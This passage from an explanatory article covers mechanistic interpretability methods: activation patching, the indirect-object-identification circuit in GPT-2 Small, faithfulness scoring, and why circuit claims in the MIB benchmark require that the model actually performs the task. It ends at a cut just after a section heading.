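# Task performance as a condition for circuit claims, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB)

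## Circuits, interventions and the MIB benchmark

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its internal parts. Much of it concerns language models, which predict what comes next in a text. A typical result is the claim that a particular set of parts, usually a small share of the network, carries out a particular task, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. This is called a circuit claim. Researchers support such claims mainly with interventions, in which they change a part's output while the model is running and measure the effect on the model's answer. If the model cannot do the task, an intervention has no performance to break or restore, and it is unclear what task the supposed circuit carries out.

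### Components, edges and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers revises these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Each head and MLP block computes an output, called its activation, and adds it to the vector. The running sum at a given position is called the residual stream. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching these techniques to non-experts, describes it as the model's running state for that token. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token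 in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

This additive arrangement allows researchers to treat the network as a graph. A component is a part whose output they can replace, such as an attention head or an MLP block. An edge is the connection through which one component's output reaches another component. Since outputs stay in the sum, edges do not only join neighbors: a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges said to carry out a task. (Some earlier work used the word in a finer sense, with meaningful directions in a model's vector space as the nodes rather than whole heads or blocks.)

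In a circuit claim, researchers assert that a particular subset of a model can still do a particular task when the rest of the model is disabled. They do not usually claim that it is the smallest such subset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this point about much of the literature in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and add that the evidence for a circuit applies only to the prompts researchers tested. A circuit for one style of question may not be the circuit for another.

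### Indirect object identification

The most studied example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* examines GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once. The rule is to name the person who is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only names that the model treats as a single token.

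Wang and colleagues first measured whether GPT-2 Small does this, before looking for a circuit. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here Mary minus John. The mean over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, however, because the model also gave probability to other words that could continue the sentence. The circuit they went on to describe concerns the choice between the two names, which the model makes very reliably, and not whether it says either name at all.

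### Activation patching in three runs

The standard tool for finding out which components matter is activation patching. It needs a second prompt, the counterfactual input, which resembles the original but changes the thing under study. For the sentence about Mary and John, a suitable counterfactual keeps the first clause and has Bob give the apple. Now no name repeats, and the sentence no longer has a single right answer. The experiment then takes three runs of the model:

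1. In the original run, the researcher feeds in the original prompt and records the logit difference.
2. In the counterfactual run, the researcher feeds in the counterfactual and saves the activations of the components.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the original prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved in run 2. All later components recompute from the altered residual stream.

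If the logit difference falls from, say, 3.0 in the original run to 1.0 in the patched run, the component was carrying information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. If nothing changes, either the component was not carrying that information or something else compensated for its loss. The researcher then repeats the patched run for the next component. Patching preserves what the two prompts have in common, such as being in English and requiring a name next, so the method does not flag components that handle only those shared features.

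Patching also works in the opposite direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, save activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". A component matters if its saved value changes the answer from Rome to Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, because it puts good values into a run that lacks them, and they call the direction in the numbered steps noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

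Noising and denoising can identify different components, as an example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose that component C gives the right output only if both A and B work. Noising either A or B breaks the behavior, so noising identifies both. Denoising only A doesn't restore the behavior, because B is still wrong. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising either A or B restores the behavior, but noising only A has no effect, because B still works. A researcher who patches single components in only one direction can therefore miss parts of such a circuit.

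A refinement called path patching applies the same idea to edges. The researcher lets a replaced activation reach only one chosen target, rather than everything downstream, and holds the other routes at their original values. This shows whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that act on those, and so on. They found 26 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, this is 1.1% of the total. Three of the classes account for most of the explanation, and they match the steps of a simple procedure for the task.

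- Duplicate Token Heads operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John", which is to say that they draw their information from that position, and their output signals that the name has occurred before and where.
- S-Inhibition Heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- Name Mover Heads, at the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately: in more than 95% of samples, the name that a Name Mover Head received came out among its five highest-scoring tokens, against less than 20% for an average head.

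Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide the same signal about repetition through a different mechanism. Negative Name Mover Heads do the reverse of copying, making the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions and so limit the loss from confident mistakes, but they did not show this.

The last class, the Backup Name Mover Heads, was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. As in the toy example where either of two components is enough, this distorts any ranking based on patching one group at a time. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the distortion in *Slaying the Hydra*. When they patched each group as a whole, the Name Mover Heads had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which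 made the backups look like the main mechanism. When they also held downstream components at their original values, so that nothing could compensate, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.60 for the backups.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by ablating the heads outside it, which means removing their contribution. They replaced each of these heads' activations with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The remaining circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

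The 87% score belongs to the 26 heads together with all the MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. When they removed every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. A high score also doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1, although the backup heads play a part when other heads fail. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit and model stayed close when heads were removed at random or by class, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

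Some evidence for the explanation comes from outside the circuit tests. If the model picks the name that does not repeat, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. The result also means that the 99.3% figure applies to their templates, not to every sentence that a person would recognize as the same task.

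### Logit difference and the faithfulness ratio

The choice of measure affects what patching finds. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. It ignores components that raise both names equally, such as those that predict only that a name comes next. It also suits the additive residual stream, because a component's contribution to the difference is roughly the same whatever the other components have done. The effect on a probability depends much more on its starting value. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is coarser still, because it changes only when a different answer becomes the most likely one.

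A known weakness of the measure is that the difference can grow either because the right answer's score rises or because the wrong answer's score falls. In a denoising experiment, where the model starts out favoring the wrong answer, a patch that only damages the model can therefore look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also checking each answer's score.

Wang and colleagues reported faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's performance, as a gap between two logit differences. A gap of 0.46 is small next to 3.56 and would be large next to 0.6, so gaps from different models and tasks do not compare well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use a ratio instead:

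f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. (Their paper subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of m but leaves f unchanged.) Suppose m(N) = 3.0, m(C) = 2.7 and m(∅) = 0. Then f = 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9, so the circuit recovers 90% of the full model's logit difference above the fully ablated baseline. The score depends on that baseline. If m(∅) were 1.0, the same circuit would score 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85.

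A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a value of 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are not rare, because a circuit that leaves out components like the Negative Name Mover Heads can produce a larger logit difference in favor of the right answer than the full model does. The ratio is also hard to interpret when the full model barely performs the task. If m(N) is 0.1 and m(∅) is 0, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.2 scores f = 2, although a logit difference of 0.1 or 0.2 is only a slight preference for the right answer.

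### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits but no agreed way to tell which were better. Mueller and colleagues write that researchers often compared new methods with older ones through ad hoc evaluations, using metrics that might not carry over to other settings. Papers on methods tended to cover one or two tasks and one or two models. Researchers also used the word "faithfulness" in two ways, because some wanted to find the components that help a model do well, while others wanted every component with an effect, including the harmful ones. MIB fixes the tasks, models, counterfactual inputs and scoring so that results from different methods can be compared. It has two circuit scores that summarize f over circuits of many sizes, CPR for the first use of faithfulness and CMD for the second.

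The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method has to find the components and edges that carry out a task from input to output. In the causal variable localization track, it has to find where the model represents a single intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. Both tracks use the same four tasks, and the second also uses a fifth, RAVEL.

| Task | Example | Answer | Track |
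|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary | both |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 38 | both |
| Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four colors labeled A to D | the letter beside brown | both |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options labeled A to D | the letter beside "from its parents" | both |
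| RAVEL | "Paris is on the continent of" | Europe | causal variable only |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them at length. They also chose MCQA and ARC, which had been studied less, because they worried that methods developed on the same few tasks might work only on those tasks. The arithmetic questions cover addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, in six phrasings. The MCQA questions contain their own answer, so they test whether a model can pick the right letter without requiring knowledge of the world. ARC, a set of grade-school science questions in an easy and a challenge part, requires both that skill and world knowledge. RAVEL asks about a city's country, continent or language and tests whether a method can isolate one of these attributes without disturbing the others.

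Each of the four shared tasks comes with training and validation data, a public test set and a private test set that submitters never see. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Two public leaderboards record the results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track and one team submitted two methods to the other track. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran their own circuit-finding method on the benchmark's public test data. MIB rates localization. It does not rate explanations of what the located components do, such as those Wang and colleagues gave for each class of head, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes benchmarks for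 such explanations as still widely lacking.

Mueller and colleagues test the methods on four pretrained models: Llama-3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma-2 2B from Google, Qwen-2.5 0.5B from Alibaba, and GPT-2 Small. The largest, Llama-3.1 8B, has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. For the circuit track, they add a fifth model, which they trained to contain a known circuit for IOI. They do not test every pretrained model on every task, since GPT-2 Small, for example, fails at nearly all of the tasks except IOI.

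## Showing that the model performs the task

A circuit can explain how a model does a task only if the model does the task. GPT-2 Small nearly always prefers the right name in IOI sentences, so Wang and colleagues could ask how it does this. On multiple-choice questions, it picks the right letter about as often as a random guesser, so there is no success to explain. A circuit-finding method could still produce a circuit for those questions by selecting the components that most affect the difference between two logits, since some components affect it more than others in any model on any prompts. A researcher could not tell from that circuit alone that the model fails at the task.

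Mueller and colleagues therefore write that, for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, the model should generally perform well on both the task and the counterfactual inputs. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) also make task performance a condition in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, which compares circuits for ten language tasks in five models. They reason that if a model cannot solve a task, "there may not be any task behavior to localize". They left out social reasoning, such as working out what another person believes, because language models are generally poor at it.

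A faithfulness score cannot replace this check because it compares the circuit with the full model, not with the right answers. Hanna and colleagues add edges until a circuit recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. A model that only slightly prefers the right answer would also have a circuit that recovers 85% of that preference.

The condition applies to the task named in the claim. A model that fails at that task does something else on the same prompts, and that behavior may have its own mechanism.

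### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) met this problem when they tried circuit methods on a large model. They tested DeepMind's Chinchilla language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters on questions from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They scored each model in two ways, by the letter of the correct option and by its text.

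| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. The 7B model scored above that on the answer text, so it contained some of the relevant knowledge, but it could not use that knowledge to produce the right letter.

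To confirm this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that require no knowledge. Each one listed four arbitrary tokens, labeled A to D, and asked which letter corresponds to one of them. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models' average loss was the same as if they had assigned equal probability to the four letters. They predicted that the answer would be A, B, C or D, but couldn't identify the correct letter. A researcher could look for the circuit that makes the 7B model answer with one of these letters, but not for a circuit that makes it choose the right one.

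Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied the 70B model, and only on six MMLU subjects in which it did particularly well, because they assumed this would make the circuit easier to identify. They suspected that scale mattered mainly because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, rather than because the task is hard for a neural network. Two years later, in MIB, Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers every question in the MCQA test correctly with 140 times fewer parameters than the 70B model. Size is therefore a poor guide to whether a model meets the condition, so researchers have to measure performance for each model and task.

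### Small denominators in the faithfulness ratio

Poor performance also makes the faithfulness ratio f unstable, because its denominator, m(N) − m(∅), becomes small. When the replacement activations come from the counterfactual input, the fully ablated model behaves exactly as the full model does on that input, so the denominator is the spread between the logit differences on the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding consistent circuits across paraphrases, measures signal size by this spread. The spread is close to zero if the model can't distinguish the prompts, but large if the prompts have different right answers and the model gets both right, because the logit difference is then positive on one and negative on the other.

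Suppose a researcher's estimate of m(C), the circuit's logit difference, is off by 0.1 logits, perhaps because the sample of prompts is small. Then f is off by 0.1 divided by its denominator.

| m(N) − m(∅) | Error in f |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 |

With a denominator of 3.0, the mistake changes a score of 0.90 to 0.93, which hardly matters. With a denominator of 0.1, it changes the score by 1, which is the difference between a circuit that recovers nothing and one that matches the model. The denominator also has its own error. If its true value is 0.1, a similar mistake can make it zero, so that f is undefined, or negative, so that a circuit with a larger logit difference gets a lower score.

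Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, ran into such cases when they looked for circuits behind a model's answers to single questions. They gave marketing questions from MMLU to a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. They scored it by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, rather than by logits. On one question the model scored −0.04, and on the changed version −0.16, so it gave the right option less probability than the average wrong one both times. A circuit that scored 0.10 then had a faithfulness of 2.15. Taken at face value, this means the circuit recovered more than twice the model's performance, even though the model had failed the question. On another question the model scored higher on the changed version (0.39) than on the original (0.17), which made the denominator negative. A circuit that scored 0.09, worse than the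 model on either version, then had a faithfulness of 1.32.

Wu and Barez propose a bounded score instead. It divides the distance between the model's score and the circuit's by the distance between the model's scores on the two versions, subtracts the result from 1, and sets any negative result to 0. The two circuits then score 0 and 0.68. The bound keeps a single question from distorting an average, but the second circuit still gets 0.68 on a question for which the model preferred the right answer more strongly after the researchers had removed the cue it was supposed to use.

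Even when a model does well overall, the denominator of faithfulness can be small on individual prompts, so the method of averaging matters. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models compute and check arithmetic, calculates a faithfulness ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Suppose m(∅) is 0 on ten prompts. On nine of them, the model's logit difference is 3.0 and the circuit's is 2.7. On the tenth, the model's is 0.1 and the circuit's is 1.1. The ratio is 0.9 on the first nine prompts and 11 on the tenth, so the average is 1.91. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 0.94, which describes the circuit much better.

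In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher found this pattern in real circuits. Some circuits that looked good on average had extremely poor scores on individual prompts, and scores tended to be worse where the spread between the full model's two runs was smaller. They conclude that these extremes often come from how the score is defined, not from a defect in the circuit. Averaging before dividing helps, but only if the average spread is well above zero, so readers need to see the raw values. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues report GPT-2 Small's raw performance on each task, for both the original and the changed inputs, alongside the normalized scores.

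### Greedy and ranked-choice scoring

To check performance, the researcher first decides what counts as a right answer. Under greedy scoring, the researcher lets the model generate its most likely token at each step and counts the answer as right only if the output matches the correct answer. Under ranked-choice scoring, the researcher compares only the listed options, such as two names or four letters, and counts the answer as right if the correct option scores highest. Any answer that is right under greedy scoring is also right under ranked-choice scoring, but an answer can be right under ranked-choice scoring and wrong under greedy scoring.

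The table shows the accuracies Mueller and colleagues report on MIB's public test sets. Greedy accuracy comes first, followed by ranked-choice accuracy in parentheses for tasks that have a fixed list of options. Bold marks the model-task pairs for which they also give circuit scores.

| Model | IOI | MCQA | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | **0.71 (1.00)** | **0.92 (0.92)** | **0.96** | **0.88** | **0.93 (0.93)** | **0.79 (0.79)** |
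| Gemma-2 2B | **0.83 (1.00)** | **1.00 (1.00)** | 0.65 | 0.43 | **0.79 (0.79)** | 0.59 (0.60) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | **0.99 (1.00)** | **1.00 (1.00)** | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.73 (0.73) | 0.58 (0.58) |
| GPT-2 Small | **0.92 (1.00)** | 0.06 (0.30) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 (0.23) | 0.03 (0.23) |

Llama, the largest of the four models, has the lowest greedy score on IOI. Under ranked-choice scoring, it puts the right name above the wrong one almost every time, so in the 29% of sentences it fails under greedy scoring, it must be generating a word that is neither name. GPT-2 Small's greedy score of 0.06 on MCQA has a different cause, because the model stays near chance even when only the four letters are compared. It then scores 0.30, or 15 of the 50 test questions, while guessing would get 12 or 13. On ARC it scores 0.23, slightly below chance. A low greedy score can therefore mean either that the model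 gives its answer in an unexpected form or that it can't pick out the right answer, and ranked-choice scoring distinguishes the two.

The right accuracy measure depends on the claim. Mueller and colleagues point out that ranked-choice accuracy is the closer match for circuit scores, which are based on the difference between two logits. They consider greedy accuracy the better match for the causal variable track, where an intervention succeeds only if the model outputs the exact token that the hypothesis predicts.

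With more than two options, even ranked-choice accuracy and the logit difference can disagree. MIB's logit difference compares the right answer with only one wrong answer, the one that would be right for the counterfactual input. Suppose the right answer is D, with a logit of 5.0, and the counterfactual's answer is C, with a logit of 3.0. The logit difference is 2.0, but if B has a logit of 5.5, the model answers B. A positive average logit difference therefore doesn't show that a model can answer four-option questions.

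Accuracy is also harder to measure when answers take up several tokens. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, so "38" is two tokens. To measure their accuracy on arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues let each model generate as many tokens as the right answer has digits and require an exact match. They do not compute circuit scores for these two models on arithmetic. *Beyond Patching* scores only the first token of longer answers, such as country names. That would be a weak test of addition, since every sum from 30 to 39 starts with the same digit.

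### The 75% threshold

Deciding whether a model performs a task well requires a threshold. Arad and colleagues write that MIB focuses on model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy, and they adopt the same rule for the shared task. Of the 24 combinations in the table, 11 meet this threshold under greedy scoring. Llama meets it on every task except IOI, Gemma on IOI, MCQA and ARC Easy, Qwen on IOI and MCQA, and GPT-2 Small only on IOI.

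These 11 combinations are the ones in bold, except that Llama on IOI also has circuit scores, even though its greedy accuracy of 0.71 is below the 75% threshold. Ranked-choice scoring justifies including it, because the circuit scores measure only the preference between the two names, and Llama almost always ranks the correct name higher.

Gemma on addition is harder to defend. Its accuracy is 0.65, and the task has no list of answer options on which it might do better. It has no circuit score, but it appears in the causal variable track, where Mueller and colleagues look for the carried digit. They use only examples that the model gets right, which partly answers the objection. But each example consists of two prompts, and the model has to solve both. If its errors on the two are independent, only about 42% of the pairs remain (0.65 × 0.65). The methods did no better than chance at finding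 the carried digit in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues think its digit-by-digit tokens probably explain why the results were worse for Gemma than for Llama, and they add that both models may lack such a variable. Weak arithmetic is another possible reason for the failure, since Gemma gets about a third of its sums wrong.

The threshold is a convention. Qwen misses it on ARC Easy by 2 points, and the standard error of its score on the 1,188 questions is about 1.3 points. The threshold also means different things for different tasks, because under ranked-choice scoring 75% is halfway from chance to perfect with two options and two-thirds of the way with four. Researchers who report the accuracy, the scoring rule and chance accuracy let readers apply a stricter or looser standard.

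### Accuracy on the counterfactual inputs

In patching experiments, the replacement activations come from the counterfactual prompt, so the model has to answer that prompt correctly too. In the causal variable track, for example, a researcher might believe that a certain vector stores the position of the right option. To test this, the researcher copies the vector from the counterfactual run into the original run and checks whether the model now chooses the option at the position that was right in the counterfactual. If the model had picked the wrong option in the counterfactual run, the vector would hold the wrong position, and the test would fail even though the researcher had found the right vector.

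For IOI and arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues found the same accuracy on the counterfactuals as on the originals. (The exception is the IOI version with three different names, which has no right answer.) Multiple choice is different. They changed the questions by moving the right option, by numbering the options instead of lettering them, and by replacing A to D with random letters such as E, Z, F and L. These are the greedy scores:

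| Task and model | Original | Option moved | Numbers | Random letters | Moved and random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
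| ARC Easy, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Qwen answers all the original MCQA questions correctly but gets only about half right when the labels are random letters. Gemma also drops below 75%. These counterfactual results suggest that part of the models' skill at finding the right option and giving its label depends on familiar labels, though both seem to have mastered the task when tested only on the original questions. In a related result, Lieberum and colleagues' account of the heads that pick the right letter in Chinchilla held only partly when the labels were random letters.

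This matters for MIB's results because Mueller and colleagues use random letters in the causal variable track for both MCQA and ARC Easy. If they applied the 75% threshold to these counterfactuals as well, only Llama would pass. The circuit track is less sensitive to this problem. Its counterfactuals enter through m(∅), so if the model is unsure about the counterfactual, the denominator of f shrinks, but it can still be large enough when the model is confident about the original.

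### Leaving out the examples a model gets wrong

A model with 80% accuracy fails on one prompt in five, and researchers have to decide whether to keep those prompts. In the causal variable track, Mueller and colleagues drop every example in which the model gets the original or any of the counterfactuals wrong. They do this because the hypothesis predicts the output after a swap, and that prediction makes sense only if the model and the hypothesized algorithm agree before the swap.

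The most obvious drawback of filtering is a smaller sample. The public MCQA test set has 50 questions. Qwen gets 60% of the counterfactuals right when the option moves and the letters are random, so about 30 questions remain. The track's main score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is how often a swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts. If the IIA on 30 questions is 0.8, its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.94. Many differences between methods would be too small to detect with an interval that wide. On ARC Easy, where Gemma still has about 650 questions after the same filter, the standard error is under 2 points.

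Dropping errors also changes the kinds of examples in the sample. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyzes this problem for chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Researchers test whether a model relies on that reasoning by editing it and checking whether the answer changes appropriately. Whether the model first gets a question right depends on both the question's difficulty and whether the model has a shortcut to the answer, so keeping only those it got right can misrepresent how much the model relies on its reasoning in general. Circuit studies that filter by correctness are open to the same bias, because the remaining prompts may be those on which a shortcut happens to work.

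Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that circuits should not be judged by successes alone, because an explanation of a model's behavior should also account for its mistakes. They sorted prompts by whether the full model got them right, using ranked-choice scoring, and measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group. On IOI, GPT-2 Small made 884 errors in 100,000 sentences. Under mean ablation, the circuit from Wang and colleagues and three found by automated methods matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuit from Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956 but matched only 15.2% of the errors, choosing the right name in most of the sentences where GPT-2 Small chose the wrong one.

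The model's errors tend to have narrow margins, so a small disturbance can flip the answer. In some settings, this accounts for part of the gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on right answers and on errors. For Llama on ARC Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues compared the errors only with right answers that had equally narrow margins, agreement on the right answers fell to 46.7%. The same adjustment barely narrowed the gap on IOI, where the circuit from Wang and colleagues still matched 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors.

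To find what the IOI circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues then made 63 additions to it, each an attention head at a particular position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. Its agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers gave these heads information from a version of the sentence with "snack" as the object, the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors it had newly reproduced. So at least some of GPT-2 Small's mistakes on IOI have identifiable causes in parts of the model that a study of only its correct answers leaves out.

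A circuit claim still requires a model that can do the task. GPT-2 Small's errors on IOI are interesting because it gets more than 99% of the sentences right. But the result means that a circuit tested only on right answers explains how the model succeeds, not everything it does on such prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for right and wrong answers, with the number of prompts in each group. This works only when the model makes enough errors. They left out MIB's addition and MCQA tasks, where the models they considered made only seven and five errors on the public test sets.

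### Different procedures behind the same answers

High accuracy shows that there is a behavior to explain, but it does not show how the model produces it. Two procedures can agree on every prompt in a test set and differ elsewhere. For example, a model might do arithmetic by carrying digits or by combining rules of thumb. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* gives an example with two rules, one that recomputes the answer from the information it depends on and one that copies a cue. Both give the correct answer to the original question. If an edit changes the answer but leaves the cue alone, only the first rule still gives the correct answer.

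MIB's accuracy figures contain a likely example. The MCQA questions state the color that they ask for, but many of the objects have a typical color, so a model could also answer from memory. Mueller and colleagues changed the object, the color, or both. Changing only one can produce a question that says a banana is pink or salmon meat is yellow. Llama's accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.70 when only the object changes and to 0.72 when only the color changes. When both change, so that the question says a banana is yellow, its accuracy is 0.96. Llama therefore probably relies partly on memorized colors. Qwen, with a sixteenth of the parameters, scores 1.00 on all three versions. The two models' scores on the original questions don't indicate this difference.

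Varied test material rules out some of the narrower procedures. MIB has six phrasings of each arithmetic problem, four in words and two in numerals. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues use different sentence templates, names and objects in the training, validation and test sets. A model or circuit that depends on one phrasing or on particular names should therefore do worse on the test set.

A model that is consistently accurate across templates may still use more than one mechanism. Wu, Tonin and Cevher took 1,000 prompts for the same task in different templates and found a circuit for each prompt. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially.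 The models also used different circuits for different templates on IOI and on a year-comparison task. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways. A researcher who pools several templates may therefore be averaging over several mechanisms, and should report both accuracy and circuits for each template.

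## Choosing the comparison inputs and replacement values

A circuit depends on both the prompts sampled and the counterfactual input paired with each one. Patching does not identify components that handle only what a prompt and its counterfactual share, so the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task that the circuit explains.

### A third name or a swapped name

MIB's IOI data include two ways of changing the second mention of John.

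| Version | Sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary |
| Third name (ABC) | "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to" | none |
| Swapped name | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | John |

Using a third name removes the repetition of John, which determines the answer. Patching from this version identifies the components that detect the repetition and pass the signal on. It doesn't push the model toward the other name, because the ABC sentence gives no reason to prefer either name.

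The swapped version reverses the answer, which fits Arad and colleagues' description of MIB's circuit track, where the interventions push a model toward the opposite of its natural answer. Patching from this version identifies the components that determine which of the two names the model chooses. However, both sentences contain a repeated name, so patching misses any component that signals only that some name occurs twice, because its output is the same in both. When Zhang and Nanda used the swap on GPT-2 Small, patching single heads revealed neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads they were looking for. The shared repetition may be part of the reason, although these heads also signal where the name occurred, which differs between the sentences.

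Both versions also miss any component that acts before the changed name. In these models, each token position receives information only from earlier positions, so every activation before the changed name is identical in the original and counterfactual runs. Neither version can therefore reveal the Previous Token Heads, which act at the word after the first "John". Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing all three names. Zhang and Nanda found that changing the second "John" revealed one of the three Name Mover Heads, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique they tried.

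The choice of counterfactual also affects the scale of the faithfulness score. Suppose the model favors Mary by 3.0 logits on the original sentence. With everything ablated, it behaves as it does on the counterfactual, so its logit difference is about 0 for the third name and about −3.0 for the swap. A circuit that cannot distinguish the names, and so favors neither, has a faithfulness of 0 with the third name but (0 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.5 with the swap.

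### Position and letter in multiple choice

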